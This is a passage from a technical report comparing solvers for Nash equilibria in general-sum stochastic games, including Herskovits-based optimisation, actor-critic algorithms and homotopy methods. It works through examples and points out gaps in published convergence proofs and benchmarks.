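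A matrix can also be too full for sparse methods well before that point. These methods have to look up where each number belongs, and Zanetti and Gondzio point out that such irregular memory access can be slow, while operations on full blocks run close to a processor's top speed. Their program therefore groups columns with the same pattern of nonzeros and treats each group as a small dense matrix. For a few hundred states, or a matrix that is a third full, ordinary dense routines may well be faster.

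A matrix with few non-zero entries per row can still have dense factors. How sparse the factors are depends on whether removing a few states would split the game into separate parts. Gondzio describes a financial planning problem with 1.01 billion variables and 353 million constraints, which an interior-point method solved in 50 minutes on 1,280 processors. The problem follows prices through a branching tree of scenarios, and removing one branching point separates everything after it from the rest of the tree.

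Agents moving on a grid produce no such tree. Two agents on a grid with L cells to a side have about L⁴ joint positions, which form a four-dimensional grid, and cutting that grid in half means removing about L³ of them. Nested dissection eliminates those positions last, when they form a full matrix. The work therefore grows as (L³)³ = L⁹, or S^(9/4) for S joint positions. The same argument gives S^(3/2) for one agent and S^(5/2) for three. With more agents, the exponent approaches 3, as for a matrix with no zeros.

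## One scheme simulated on a terrain-exploration game

Operation counts measure the work in one step of a solver, but not how many steps it needs or whether it ends at an equilibrium. Prasad and Bhatnagar ran their solver once on the terrain game, with two agents and two objects. A single run on one game can show that the method sometimes works, but not how often.

### Why simpler methods failed

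Besides the size of the problem, Prasad and Bhatnagar name two difficulties: the feasible region isn't convex, and steepest descent runs into its boundaries.

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Player 2's constraints already define a nonconvex region in the keep-or-send game. Suppose state 2 has a value of 4 for player 2. If player 1 never sends, a value of 0 for state 1 satisfies the constraints. If player 1 sends with probability 2/3, a value of 16/3 satisfies them. Halfway between these points, player 1 sends with probability 1/3 and state 1 has a value of 8/3, which is below the minimum of 10/3 that constraint (a) then requires.

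Steepest descent fails because the objective f adds up the slack in constraint (a), weighted by the strategies. The fastest way to lower f is to use up the slack, which leads straight to the boundary. In the keep-or-send game with p = q = 1/2, the lowest feasible values are 4 and 4.8 for player 1 and 4.8 and 4 for player 2, which give f = 0.4. From here, steepest descent raises p and lowers player 2's value for state 1. But a higher p makes state 1 worth more to player 2, so the constraint requires that value to rise.

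Prasad and Bhatnagar first tried to alternate between values and strategies, holding one fixed while improving the other. The problem splits into one linear programme per player when the strategies are fixed, and into a small problem for each state when the values are fixed. Prasad and Bhatnagar call these small problems linear too, but these contain products of the two players' probabilities when both players move in a state. Alternation failed in the simulations, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a general convergence guarantee for methods of this type.

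This happens in the keep-or-send game. With the values fixed as above, the constraints require p ≤ 1/2 and q ≥ 1/2, and the objective is 4q − 2p − 0.6. The best choice is again p = q = 1/2, so alternation stops immediately, although the equilibrium is at p = 2/3 and q = 5/12. Raising p to 0.51 and player 2's value for state 1 to 4.84 at the same time would have lowered f.

### The modified Herskovits method

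The solver therefore changes values and strategies together and stays strictly inside the constraints. It starts from uniform strategies, in which every action in a state is equally likely. It then uses one linear programme per player to find values that satisfy (a) with a small margin. Prasad and Bhatnagar run only the first phase of the simplex method, which looks for a feasible point. The linear programmes aren't strictly necessary, because (a) also holds if every state has the same value, set slightly above the largest possible one-round reward divided by 1 − β. In the terrain game at β = 3/4, any shared value above 4 would work.

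Each step then computes a direction in the two stages that Herskovits designed. The first stage solves the system with the matrix H and gives a direction d₀ that lowers f. Along d₀, a constraint that already holds with equality doesn't change to first order, so a curved boundary could still block the step. The second stage changes the condition on each constraint to

∇gⱼᵀd = −wⱼgⱼγⱼ − ρ|d₀|²,

where ρ is a small positive number. For a constraint at its boundary, gⱼ is zero and the right-hand side is negative, so d points back into the feasible region.

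Turning away from the boundary makes the descent less steep. The rate at which f changes along d equals the rate along d₀ plus ρ|d₀|² times the sum of the first-stage multipliers. The method caps ρ so that d keeps at least a chosen fraction (one half in the simulation) of the rate of descent along d₀.

Herskovits's original method tries a step of length 1 and keeps shortening it until f has fallen enough and the constraints hold. Prasad and Bhatnagar replace this search with an exact calculation. In a two-player game, f is cubic and the constraints are at most quadratic. Along a straight line, f therefore becomes a cubic in the step length t,

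f(t) = d₀ + d₁t + d₂t² + d₃t³,

where the coefficients d₀ to d₃ are now plain numbers. Its turning points come from the quadratic formula, and so do the values of t that each constraint allows. On the line between the two feasible points in the convexity example, constraint (a) for player 2 in state 1 reduces to t(1 − t) ≤ 0. It allows t = 0 and t ≥ 1 but nothing in between.

The solver intersects the ranges that the constraints allow. If the cubic has a minimum at a positive t, the solver compares f there, or at the nearest allowed points, with f at the longest allowed step. Otherwise it takes the longest allowed step. With more players, these formulas no longer apply.

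The solver stops when the direction or the step length is close to zero. It then reports the strategies and the bound ε = f/(1 − β) on how much any player could gain by deviating.

### What the simulation found

With β = 0.75, the objective f was about 102.37 at the first feasible point and close to zero when the method stopped after 278 iterations. The bound on a player's gain from deviating is 4f, or about 409 at the start. Rewards lie between −1/2 and 1 a round, so no player can gain more than 6, and the bound is informative only once f falls below 1.5. Prasad and Bhatnagar chart the final objective but don't state its value, so readers can't calculate the final ε precisely.

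In the final strategies, each agent heads for a definite cell unless the other agent is nearby, in which case it randomises. Prasad and Bhatnagar expected this because agents are penalised for landing on the same cell. The strategies also settled sooner in cells near the objects than in cells further away.

They report no run times, no second problem size and no comparison with another solver. The earlier operation counts give a rough idea of the time. At ten billion operations a second, 278 dense factorisations of H would take nearly 12 hours, and sparse ones under half an hour. But the results don't show whether an 8×8 grid would also need about 278 iterations, or several thousand. The authors also describe only one starting point, so the run doesn't show whether others lead to the same equilibrium, or to any.

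### Stopping at a point that is not an equilibrium

Herskovits's proof guarantees convergence only to a KKT point, and it assumes that the gradients of the active constraints (those that hold with equality) are linearly independent. That assumption can fail at an equilibrium. The programme has one free variable for each pair of a probability and a shortfall, and at an equilibrium at least one of the two is zero. If an unused action is exactly as good as the ones in use, both are zero for that action. There are then more active constraints than variables, so the constraints' gradients can't be independent.

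Prasad and Bhatnagar also ask when a KKT point is an equilibrium. Number the pairs k = 1, 2, …, and write πₖ for the probability and hₖ for the shortfall. The objective is the sum of the products πₖhₖ, so by the product rule

∇f = Σₖ (πₖ∇hₖ + hₖ∇πₖ).

At a KKT point there are also multipliers λₖ and μₖ, for the constraints hₖ ≥ 0 and πₖ ≥ 0, with

∇f = Σₖ (λₖ∇hₖ + μₖ∇πₖ), λₖhₖ = 0 and μₖπₖ = 0.

Subtracting one expression for ∇f from the other gives

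Σₖ [(πₖ − λₖ)∇hₖ + (hₖ − μₖ)∇πₖ] = 0.

If all the gradients in this sum were linearly independent, every coefficient would have to be zero. Each λₖ would then equal πₖ, so λₖhₖ = 0 would become πₖhₖ = 0, the condition for an equilibrium.

Prasad and Bhatnagar turn this into a test. They take the gradients of the inactive constraints, remove the part of each that is a linear combination of the active constraints' gradients, and use the rank of a matrix to check whether the remainders are linearly independent. A KKT point that passes is an equilibrium. They conclude that if every KKT point of a game passes, any method that reaches KKT points will find an equilibrium.

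However, a counting argument that is not in the paper shows that no point can pass the test. Each pair contributes two gradients but only one free variable, so at most half of the gradients can be independent. Even the equilibrium of the keep-or-send game fails it. The user therefore still has to check whether f is zero.

Prasad and Bhatnagar don't give an example of a KKT point that isn't an equilibrium, but it is easy to construct one. Take a game with a single state and these rewards for players 1 and 2:

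| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Player 2 always does better with left, so player 1 should play top. This is the only equilibrium.

Suppose player 1 always plays bottom and player 2 plays left half the time. Top and bottom are equally good for player 1, but player 2 loses 1 whenever they play right, so f = 1/2. If player 2 plays left with probability 1/2 + x for some small x > 0, their expected loss falls by x. But top becomes better than bottom by 4x, and player 1 isn't playing it, so f rises by 4x − x = 3x. f also rises if player 2 plays left less often or player 1 starts to play top, so the point is a local minimum. Its active gradients are linearly independent, so it is also a KKT point that satisfies Herskovits's assumption.

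A solver could well end up there. With uniform strategies and the lowest feasible values, f is 0.75. If player 1 plays top with probability 0.6, f is at least 0.8, whatever player 2 does. A solver that starts from uniform strategies and lowers f in small steps can't move that probability past 0.6, so it never reaches the equilibrium. A long step might jump across.

Sparse factorisation doesn't help with this problem. It computes the same directions in less time, so the method reaches the same wrong point sooner. Faster steps do let the user try more starting strategies in the same time, but there is no guarantee that any of them will succeed.

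### OFF-SGSP and ON-SGSP

In *General-sum stochastic games*, Prasad and Bhatnagar (2012) split the programme into a sub-problem for each player and state and derived conditions that identify equilibria exactly. In *Two-Timescale Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2015) built two algorithms on a simpler version of these conditions. Neither algorithm needs to solve a large linear system.

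Both are actor-critic algorithms, which means that one update (the critic) estimates the values of the current strategies while another (the actor) changes the strategies. OFF-SGSP requires the rewards and transition probabilities of the game. Its critic moves each value towards the average worth of the actions in use:

vᵢ(s) ← vᵢ(s) + c Σₐ πᵢ(s,a)[Qᵢ(s,a) − vᵢ(s)].

Its actor changes each probability according to

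πᵢ(s,a) ← πᵢ(s,a) − b √πᵢ(s,a) |Qᵢ(s,a) − vᵢ(s)| sgn(∂f/∂πᵢ(s,a)),

and then adjusts the results so that they are valid probabilities. Here b and c are step sizes, and sgn is a smoothed version of the sign function. The changes lower f, though not along the steepest direction.

ON-SGSP learns from play, without knowing the game in advance. After each round, it computes an error rⱼ + βvⱼ(s′) − vⱼ(s) for every player j, which measures how much better the round went for that player than the current values predicted. It uses these errors to update the values. For each of its own actions, each player also keeps a running average of the errors summed over all players, and uses the sign of that average in place of the derivative.

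Prasad and colleagues claim that each algorithm converges to stationary equilibria when all agents use it. They assume that b shrinks faster than c, so that the values keep up with the strategies, and that play can get from every state to every other under all strategies. The terrain game doesn't meet the second condition, because agents never put objects back. For such games they suggest occasionally restarting play from a random state.

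### A gap in the convergence proof

The proof must show that the algorithms cannot settle at a point where a player would benefit from an unused action. Prasad and colleagues argue that such a point is unstable because the update would raise that action's probability. But the direction of the change depends on ∂f/∂πᵢ(s,a), which by their own formula is minus the sum of all players' gains from the action. The update therefore lowers the probability of an action that helps the player who takes it but hurts the others more in total.

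For example, in the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. When one player defects from mutual cooperation, that player gains 2 and the other loses 3. Their total payoff falls by 1, so the update makes defection less likely. Mutual cooperation is a stable limit of the algorithm, although either player could gain 2 a round by defecting.

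Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and a player who switches from it to cooperating loses 1 while the other gains 4. The update therefore moves away from the equilibrium once either player gives cooperation any probability. The game has a single state, so it meets the condition on reaching every state.

The failure doesn't show up in the objective f either. The critic drives f towards zero whatever the strategies are, and f = 0 implies an equilibrium only if constraint (a) holds, which neither algorithm enforces. Prasad and colleagues plot f for OFF-SGSP on a game with 81 states and note that it should go to zero at an equilibrium, but f reaching zero wouldn't show that the strategies are an equilibrium.

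### Tests of ON-SGSP

Prasad and colleagues compared ON-SGSP with two older learning algorithms. NashQ computes an equilibrium of a one-round game in every round, and Friend-Q has each player assume that the others will cooperate with it. The first test was a one-state game with three actions per player, one pure equilibrium and one mixed. Out of 100 runs of 10,000 rounds each, ON-SGSP reached an equilibrium in all 100, Friend-Q in 60 and NashQ in five.

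ON-SGSP reached the mixed equilibrium 99 times and the pure equilibrium once. This result is hard to reconcile with the published update rule, which favours actions that raise the players' total reward. That total is 2 at the pure equilibrium and 1 for every other combination of actions.

The second test was the game with 810,000 states, in which two agents on a 30×30 grid try to stay close together.

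| Algorithm | Where the agents ended up | Rounds needed | Time for 50 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON-SGSP | within a 4×4 area | about 20 million | about 42 minutes |
| NashQ | within an 8×8 area, strategies still changing | about 50 million | nearly 50 hours |
| Friend-Q | within an 8×8 area in a corner | about 30,000 | about 33 minutes |

These results show that ON-SGSP can run on a very large game, but they are weak evidence that it finds equilibria. Both agents receive the same reward, so an action that benefits one always benefits the other, and the flaw in the update can't show up. Prasad and colleagues also measured the distance between the agents rather than how much either could gain by deviating. Twenty million rounds average about 25 per state, and each state away from the edges has 25 combinations of actions, so the algorithm would try each combination about once if it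 visited all states equally often.

The step sizes also broke the proof's assumption that the strategies change more slowly than the values. After the first thousand rounds, b was 1/n^0.75 and c was 1/n, so the strategies changed faster. By round 20 million, b was about 67 times as large as c. Every so often, the program added a small amount to every probability to encourage exploration and push the strategies away from unstable points. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, the algorithm could converge to an unstable point without these additions.

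They didn't run OFF-SGSP on the large game because they considered it infeasible. Their own formula gives about 1.1 billion multiplications per iteration, which would take about a tenth of a second at ten billion multiplications per second. Ten thousand iterations would take around 18 minutes, although a game this size might need many more.

In a further experiment, ON-SGSP treated all positions with the same horizontal and vertical distances between the agents as one case. This cut the number of cases from 810,000 to 900, and the algorithm settled within 200,000 rounds, or about five seconds. The reduction is specific to this game. In the terrain game, for example, the agents' distances from the objects matter too.

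### Later work

Later researchers have mostly criticised how such algorithms scale and what information they need. Chen and Li (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Gradient for Nash Equilibria Learning of General-sum Stochastic Games*, repeat without question the claim that the actor-critic method converges to an equilibrium. They object that such algorithms store a table of estimates, which becomes too large when players have very many actions.

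ON-SGSP also requires every agent to see the others' rewards. Prasad and colleagues defend this requirement by citing a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell that rules out convergence to equilibrium if players ignore each other's rewards. The survey *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) treats most update rules in this literature as ways to compute an equilibrium, not as descriptions of how self-interested players would learn.

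Chen and Li's algorithm needs only each agent's own reward, but its guarantee depends on a different condition, that a related Minty variational inequality has a solution. They point out that following each player's own gradient isn't guaranteed to converge in general-sum games, because there is usually no single function that all the players' changes improve. Replacing the summed gains in ON-SGSP with each player's own gain would fix the prisoner's dilemma example, but it would not by itself provide a proof of convergence.

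In *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data* (2016), Pérolat, Strub and colleagues instead build the missing constraint into the objective. They add up two errors for each player: the gap between the values and what the current strategies produce, and the gap between the values and what the player's best reply would produce. Both are zero only at an equilibrium. At mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the first is zero but the second is 2, so this objective rules out mutual cooperation as an equilibrium, while f does not.

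Pérolat and colleagues also prove that a small total error limits how much players can gain by deviating, averaged over players and states. A player could still gain a lot in a few states. Their objective allows neural networks to replace tables for representing values and strategies, but it isn't convex either, so a gradient-based method can still stop at a local minimum.

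## Solvers compared on randomly generated games

Prasad and Bhatnagar's evidence came from a single game. Other tests run solvers on many games with random payoffs and transition probabilities, and record how long each solver takes and how often it fails. Most of the solvers compared this way are homotopy methods, which start from the equilibrium of an easy game and follow it as that game gradually changes into the hard one.

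### The stochastic tracing procedure

Herings and Peeters developed the first method with a proof that it converges to a stationary equilibrium in almost every stochastic game. Their stochastic tracing procedure, published as a working paper in 2000 and in a journal in 2004, extends an idea that Harsanyi and Selten used for one-round games. All players start with the same prior, a fixed guess about how everyone will play. At stage t, each player expects the others to follow the prior with probability 1 − t and their current strategies with probability t. At t = 0 no player responds to the others' current strategies, so the game splits into a separate Markov decision process for each player, and at t = 1 it is the original game.

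In the keep-or-send game, the whole path can be worked out by hand. Player 1 prefers to keep if they expect player 2 to send with probability above 5/12, and to send if they expect less. Player 2 prefers to keep if they expect player 1 to send with probability below 2/3, and to send if they expect more. If the prior is that each player sends half the time, both expect 1/2 at t = 0, so both keep.

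| t | p (player 1 sends) | q (player 2 sends) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6 | rises from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 1/6 to 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1 | rises from 0 to 1/4 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 1/2 + 1/(6t), falling to 2/3 | 1/2 − 1/(12t), rising to 5/12 |

The path has a corner wherever a player starts or stops using an action, because a different set of equations then applies. Even with three players, two states and two actions per player in each state, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible sets of actions in use. Herings and Peeters smooth out the corners with the change of variables from the start of the report, so they don't have to switch between sets of equations.

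At t = 1/6 and t = 1/3 the strategies change while t stays constant. In other problems t can even decrease. *A User's Guide to Solving Dynamic Stochastic Games Using the Homotopy Method* (Borkovsky, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2010) gives a one-variable equation with three solutions when its parameter is 0.3, at x = 0.610, 0.707 and 0.783. All three lie on a single path, along which the parameter rises past 0.3, falls back below it, and then rises past it again. A solver that raised the parameter in small steps and solved the equation again each time would lose the path at the first turn. Homotopy solvers therefore measure progress by distance along the path and treat t as one more unknown. With n equations, the Jacobian then has n rows and n + 1 columns. The path has a definite direction at every point where those n rows are linearly independent.

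For almost every game and prior, exactly one path starts at t = 0. It can't branch, stop partway or return to where it began, so it has to end at t = 1, at an equilibrium. Any other equilibria are joined in pairs by separate paths, so almost every stochastic game has an odd number of stationary equilibria.

Herings and Peeters tested the procedure on five random games with two states, three players and two actions, at β = 0.95. They ran each game from five random priors. The 25 runs took 1.26 seconds on average, and none took longer than 1.65 seconds. The five priors led to an average of 1.6 different equilibria per game. They used the most robust of three path-following algorithms in the HOMPACK software package. It was also generally the slowest and stored the Jacobian as a dense matrix, but this hardly mattered with only 18 unknowns besides t.

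### A path without corners

Dang and colleagues build the path so that it never has corners in the first place. They multiply each player's payoffs by 1 − t and add a logarithmic barrier, the term

t² Σₐ π⁰ᵢ(s,a) ln πᵢ(s,a),

where π⁰ is any starting strategy that gives every action a positive probability. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so every action stays in use until t reaches zero. In this method t runs from 1 down to 0. At t = 1 the payoffs vanish, π equals π⁰ and every value is 1, so there is nothing to solve at the start. The tracing procedure, by contrast, has to solve a decision problem for each player first.

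If we start the keep-or-send game from p = q = 1/2, player 1's equations along the path are

v₁(1) = (1 − t)(1 + ¾v₁(1)) + t²/(2(1 − p))

v₁(1) = (1 − t)·¾v₁(2) + t²/(2p)

v₁(2) = (1 − t)[(1 − q)(3 + ¾v₁(2)) + q·¾v₁(1)] + t²

and player 2 has three more of the same form.

Solvers follow such a path with the two kinds of step described earlier, a predictor step along the path's direction and a Newton corrector step. Each step requires solving a linear system, which here has six unknowns. At t = 1, both p and q fall by 0.25 per unit decrease in t, so a predictor step to t = 0.8 gives p = q = 0.45. This is slightly off because the path curves. One corrector step with t held at 0.8 gives p = 0.4365 and q = 0.4319, both within 0.0002 of the true path. The solver makes its next prediction from there.

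The path passes through p = 0.39 and q = 0.22 at t = 0.5, then p = 0.78 and q = 0.24 at t = 0.25, and ends at the equilibrium, where p = 2/3 and q = 5/12. Early on, both players send less often because future payoffs count for little and keeping gives 1 immediately. As t falls, the payoff of 3 per round that player 1 can get in the other state begins to matter more.

In the general system, the barrier changes the complementarity condition from "probability times shortfall equals zero" to

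πᵢ(s,a)·gᵢ(s,a) = t²π⁰ᵢ(s,a),

which is the interior-point condition from the discussion of linear systems, with a different μ for each action. Dang and colleagues then replace each pair by a single unknown y:

π = [(√(y² + 4t√π⁰) + y)/2]², g = [(√(y² + 4t√π⁰) − y)/2]².

The product equals t²π⁰ for every y, so the solver can drop that equation, which removes nearly half of the unknowns. At t = 0 the two formulas become max(0,y)² and max(0,−y)², the same substitution that Herings and Peeters use. When t is positive, both the probability and the shortfall stay above zero.

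The method provably converges for every game if the solver adds a small random perturbation to rule out degenerate cases. In the tests, it always converged without the perturbation. But Dang and colleagues point out that they can bound only the work per iteration, not the number of iterations, and finding the end of a given path can be PSPACE-complete. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) notes that, for general smooth problems, a homotopy path may be exponentially long or pass very close to points where the Jacobian loses rank.

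### The barrier method against the tracing procedure

Dang and colleagues compared their method with a 2020 version of the tracing procedure that can start from any strategy. They drew payoffs between −10 and 10, set β to 0.95, ran each setting ten times and reported averages. Both methods ran in MATLAB on the same 2 GHz computer. The following results are for games in which they set no payoffs to zero.

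| Players, states, actions | Barrier: seconds | Barrier: iterations | Tracing: seconds | Tracing: iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5 | 25 | 1,987 | 85 | 4,188 |
| 2, 5, 5 | 122 | 3,840 | 715 | 9,776 |
| 5, 2, 5 | 85 | 574 | 887 | 4,369 |

The barrier method was about three times as fast as the tracing procedure in the smallest of these games and ten times as fast with five players, mostly because it took fewer iterations. With five players, an iteration took about 150 milliseconds with the barrier method and 200 with the tracing procedure, and the tracing procedure needed nearly eight times as many iterations. Finding its starting point took only 4% of its time.

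These times mostly measure work other than linear algebra. The five-player game has 60 unknowns, and factorising a dense matrix of that size takes about 144,000 operations. A processor doing ten billion operations a second would need around 14 microseconds, a ten-thousandth of the time an iteration took. Even with several factorisations per iteration, nearly all of the time must have gone elsewhere, probably on running the MATLAB code that evaluates the equations. Sparse factorisation would therefore not have made these runs noticeably faster.

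In a further test, Dang and colleagues ran only the barrier method, on games with three to five players, five to eight states and five to eight actions. The slowest average they report is 27,626 seconds, or 7.7 hours, for five players, five states and eight actions. They left out any setting that took more than 30,000 seconds, which removed six of the 16 five-player settings, including the largest, with eight states and eight actions.

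The average growth in time for each added state or action, measured from five to eight, was as follows.

| Added to the game | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, with five actions | ×1.8 | ×1.5 | ×1.8 |
| One action, with five states | ×1.7 | ×1.6 | ×2.5 |

With five states and five actions, adding a fourth player multiplied the time by 2.3, and adding a fifth multiplied it by 3.2. With eight actions, adding the fifth player multiplied it by 12. This fits the earlier count of payoffs, in which an extra player adds more payoffs when there are more actions, and vice versa.

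The averages are rough enough that, with three players and eight actions, games with eight states took less time than games with seven (3,117 seconds against 4,137). In these larger games, each payoff had a 95% chance of being zero. In the smaller tests, games with more zeros were generally faster to solve, so games of this size with full payoff tables would probably take longer.

### PATH: faster when it works

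PATH is a widely used general solver for complementarity problems, based on work that Dirkse and Ferris published in 1995. It takes the game in the complementarity form given at the start of the report. At each step, PATH replaces the nonlinear functions with linear approximations at the current point and solves the resulting linear complementarity problem by pivoting, in effect working out which actions are in use and their probabilities. It then moves towards that solution and repeats. Some steps may temporarily increase the error, which helps the solver get past points where it would get stuck if every step had to reduce the error.

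Each of these steps can be long, whereas a homotopy method has to stay close to its path. But PATH has no path that is certain to lead to an equilibrium, so it can fail. Dang and colleagues ran both solvers on ten random games for each number of players from two to five. These games have five states and two actions according to their text, but two states and five actions according to their table. The averages below come from their times for the individual games.

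| Players | Solved by PATH | PATH, on those games | Barrier, on those games | Barrier, on all ten | PATH first, then barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 s | 6.9 s | 8.5 s | 3.2 s |
| 3 | 8 of 10 | 1.9 s | 13.4 s | 15.6 s | 6.8 s |
| 4 | 6 of 10 | 4.3 s | 27.1 s | 23.4 s | 11.4 s |
| 5 | 4 of 10 | 20.6 s | 55.5 s | 48.1 s | 46.5 s |

The barrier method solved all 40 games. On the games that PATH also solved, PATH was about seven times as fast with two players and nearly three times as fast with five.

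An average over solved games leaves out the games on which a solver failed, which can make an unreliable solver look better than it is. A fairer measure is the total time needed to find an equilibrium, including time spent on failed runs. The last column shows this time for a user who runs PATH first and switches to the barrier method if PATH fails. Dang and colleagues give no times for failures, so the column assumes that a failed PATH run takes as long as an average successful one. On that assumption, trying PATH first more than halves the time with up to four players and makes almost no difference with five.

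Another option is to restart PATH from a different point. If each attempt at a five-player game had an independent 40% chance of success, finding an equilibrium would take about 51 seconds on average, close to the barrier method's 48. But the attempts may not be independent, and PATH might fail on some games from nearly every starting point. The reported results are not enough to tell, since they include only one PATH result per game. Still, the games that PATH failed to solve don't seem to be simply the hardest ones. With five players, the barrier method took less time on average on the six games that PATH failed to solve (43 seconds) than on the four that it solved.

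Ten games are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, so Dang and colleagues also ran 100 games for each of a range of sizes. PATH's success rate fell as they added players, states or actions, and it fell fastest with states. The barrier method again solved every game. PATH would be a poor choice for games with many states if random games were typical. But Newton-type methods like PATH also depend on their starting point, and these tests don't allow for an economist starting from the solution to a similar model.

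### Which equilibrium the solver finds

Two solvers can find different equilibria of the same game, some less plausible than others. In *Computing perfect stationary equilibria in stochastic games*, Li, Dang and Herings (2024) look for equilibria that survive small mistakes. A perfect stationary equilibrium is a limit of strategies in which players choose every action with at least a tiny probability, and choose each inferior action with no more than that probability.

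In one of Li and colleagues' examples, player 1's two actions are equally good if player 2 is certain to play their own first action. If player 2 might slip, player 1 can lose 1 by choosing the second action, so only the first makes sense. From one starting point, the 2022 barrier method ended with player 1 choosing the first action only 60% of the time, which is an equilibrium but not a perfect one. The method missed the perfect equilibrium in all ten further runs from random starting points, while Li and colleagues' new method found it every time. Both outcomes pass a check that no player can gain by deviating, so that check can't distinguish them.

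The new method keeps every probability above a floor that shrinks in proportion to t. It switches off the barrier just before the end of the path, and the floor then falls to zero. Li and colleagues also rewrite the system to eliminate the separate equation for each player's value in each state. On large random games, this cut the average time by 12% to 34%.

Li and colleagues solved games with up to seven players. Games with seven players, four states and four actions took an average of 6,018 seconds to solve. As in earlier tests, solving time grew most with the number of players. The new method took about a tenth as long as one that uses a quadratic penalty in place of the logarithm. The new method's times can't be compared directly with those from 2022 because the share of zero payoffs was different.

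### Logarithmic tracing and sGameSolver

Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues combine the two approaches in *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure*. As in Herings and Peeters's procedure, players start from a prior and gradually take account of what the others actually do. A logarithmic penalty keeps every action in use until the end, so the path has no corners. Their procedure is guaranteed to converge for every finite discounted game, whereas the original was guaranteed to converge for almost every one.

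The method is available in sGameSolver, a free Python package that also offers a homotopy based on quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always, and become more precise as the path advances. The developers find this homotopy more robust, while logarithmic tracing allows a search for several equilibria by changing the prior. In the documentation's example, the quantal response homotopy solves a random game with 64 states, two players and four actions in 247 steps and 15 seconds. sGameSolver's *Interacting with the solver* describes the same predictor–corrector scheme as above.

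Eibelshäuser and colleagues timed logarithmic tracing on games of many sizes, using 100 random games per size for the shorter runs and ten for the longer ones. Under 1% of runs failed at first with the default settings. Dang and colleagues tested some of the same sizes. The times below are for games with five states and eight actions.

| Players | Eibelshäuser and colleagues | Dang and colleagues |
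|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 second | 1,109 seconds |
| 4 | 4 seconds | 2,256 seconds |
| 5 | 53 seconds | 27,626 seconds |

With five players, the gap is a factor of about 500. The two groups used different computers, programming languages and payoff distributions, so the table doesn't show that logarithmic tracing is the better method. Since arithmetic took up so little of the MATLAB runs, much of the gap may come from the code. A fair test would run both methods in the same program on the same games, as Dang and colleagues did with the older tracing procedure. Nobody seems to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026. Hou's 2026 path-following method, for example, is for game trees.

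With few players and many states, solving the linear systems begins to affect the running time. The following times are for logarithmic tracing with two players and two actions.

| States | Unknowns | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 5 seconds |
| 200 | 1,200 | 34 seconds |
| 400 | 2,400 | 5 minutes 6 seconds |
| 800 | 4,800 | 49 minutes 14 seconds |

Doubling the number of states multiplied the time by about 7, 9 and 10. Dense factorisation alone would multiply it by 8. For the largest game, one dense factorisation takes about 7 seconds at ten billion operations a second, so around 400 would fit in 49 minutes. Linear algebra could therefore account for most of the time.

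The cost of dense factorisation explains less of the increase in solving time when there are many players. With 200 states and two actions, going from two players to five raised the average time from 34 seconds to 6 hours and 40 minutes, a factor of about 700. The number of unknowns grew only from 1,200 to 3,000, which makes dense factorisation 16 times as much work. The rest of the increase must come from filling in larger matrices, taking more steps or both, but the published timings don't separate these causes.

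### What random games leave out

Eibelshäuser and colleagues write out their solver's Jacobian in full, and it has many zeros even in a random game. But the equation for each action involves the player's own value in every state that can come next, which in most random games is nearly every state.

For their timings on games with repeated payoff values, Eibelshäuser and colleagues generated transitions by drawing 2S times at random from the S states for each combination of actions, so about 86% of all states have a positive probability of coming next. In the terrain game, at most 81 of the 647 states can follow any given state, and the share would be far smaller on a larger grid.

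If every state can follow every other, the share of non-zero entries in the Jacobian approaches A/(N(1 + A)²) as the number of states grows. For two players and two actions, that is 11%, or about 2.6 million non-zero entries in the 800-state game. If each state could lead to only five states, including itself, there would be about 32,000, or 0.14%. A sparse solver might handle this second game many times faster, but tests on the usual random games would never show the difference, so they can make sparse methods look less useful than they are in practice.

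Random transitions also weaken the connection between states. When every action leads to a broad mixture of all the states, the future is worth nearly the same whatever the players do, so each state is close to a separate one-round game with a constant added to the payoffs. In the four states shown in sGameSolver's documentation for its 64-state example, one player's values range only from 14.76 to 15.09 and the other's from 15.61 to 15.75. In the keep-or-send game, by contrast, player 1's equilibrium value is a third higher in state 2 than in state 1, and the whole difficulty comes from players moving the game between states to their own advantage. Random games barely test how well a solver handles this difficulty.

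Random payoffs also rarely produce exact ties, which are common in models with simple rules. Eibelshäuser and colleagues tested the effect of ties by restricting payoffs to the eleven values 0, 0.1, …, 1. Their method took only 11% longer on average than on games with unrestricted payoffs, so such ties seem to be a minor problem for it.

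## Economic models with thousands of states

Most economic models have structure that random games lack. In a typical model of competing firms, each firm moves up or down one step at a time, so only a few states can follow any given state. A solver can also treat similar firms as interchangeable. This structure has let economists solve far larger games than the random ones above. Doraszelski and Judd (2012), in *Avoiding the curse of dimensionality in dynamic stochastic games*, report that applications of the standard model range from hundreds of states to millions.

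### Firms on a quality ladder

In 1994, Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire published a model and an algorithm that much of this literature still uses. In the model, N firms sell competing products, and each product has one of L quality levels. Each period, the firms set prices, earn profits that depend on the quality of all the products, and decide how much to invest in improving their own.

In Doraszelski and Judd's version, an investment of x succeeds with probability 3x/(1 + 3x) and raises quality by one level. Independently, each product loses a level with probability 0.7. A firm that invests 1 therefore moves up with probability 0.225, moves down with probability 0.175 and stays at the same level with probability 0.6. Because investment is a continuous choice, a firm has a single best investment in each state and no reason to randomise. The joint problem then has two unknowns for each firm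 in each state, its value and its investment.

A state lists the quality of every firm, so a game with N firms and L quality levels has Lᴺ states. With the 18 levels that Pakes and McGuire used, a two-firm game has 324 states and an eight-firm game has 18⁸, or about 11 billion. Adding a nineteenth level to the eight-firm game would increase the number of states by about half, while adding a ninth firm would multiply it by 18.

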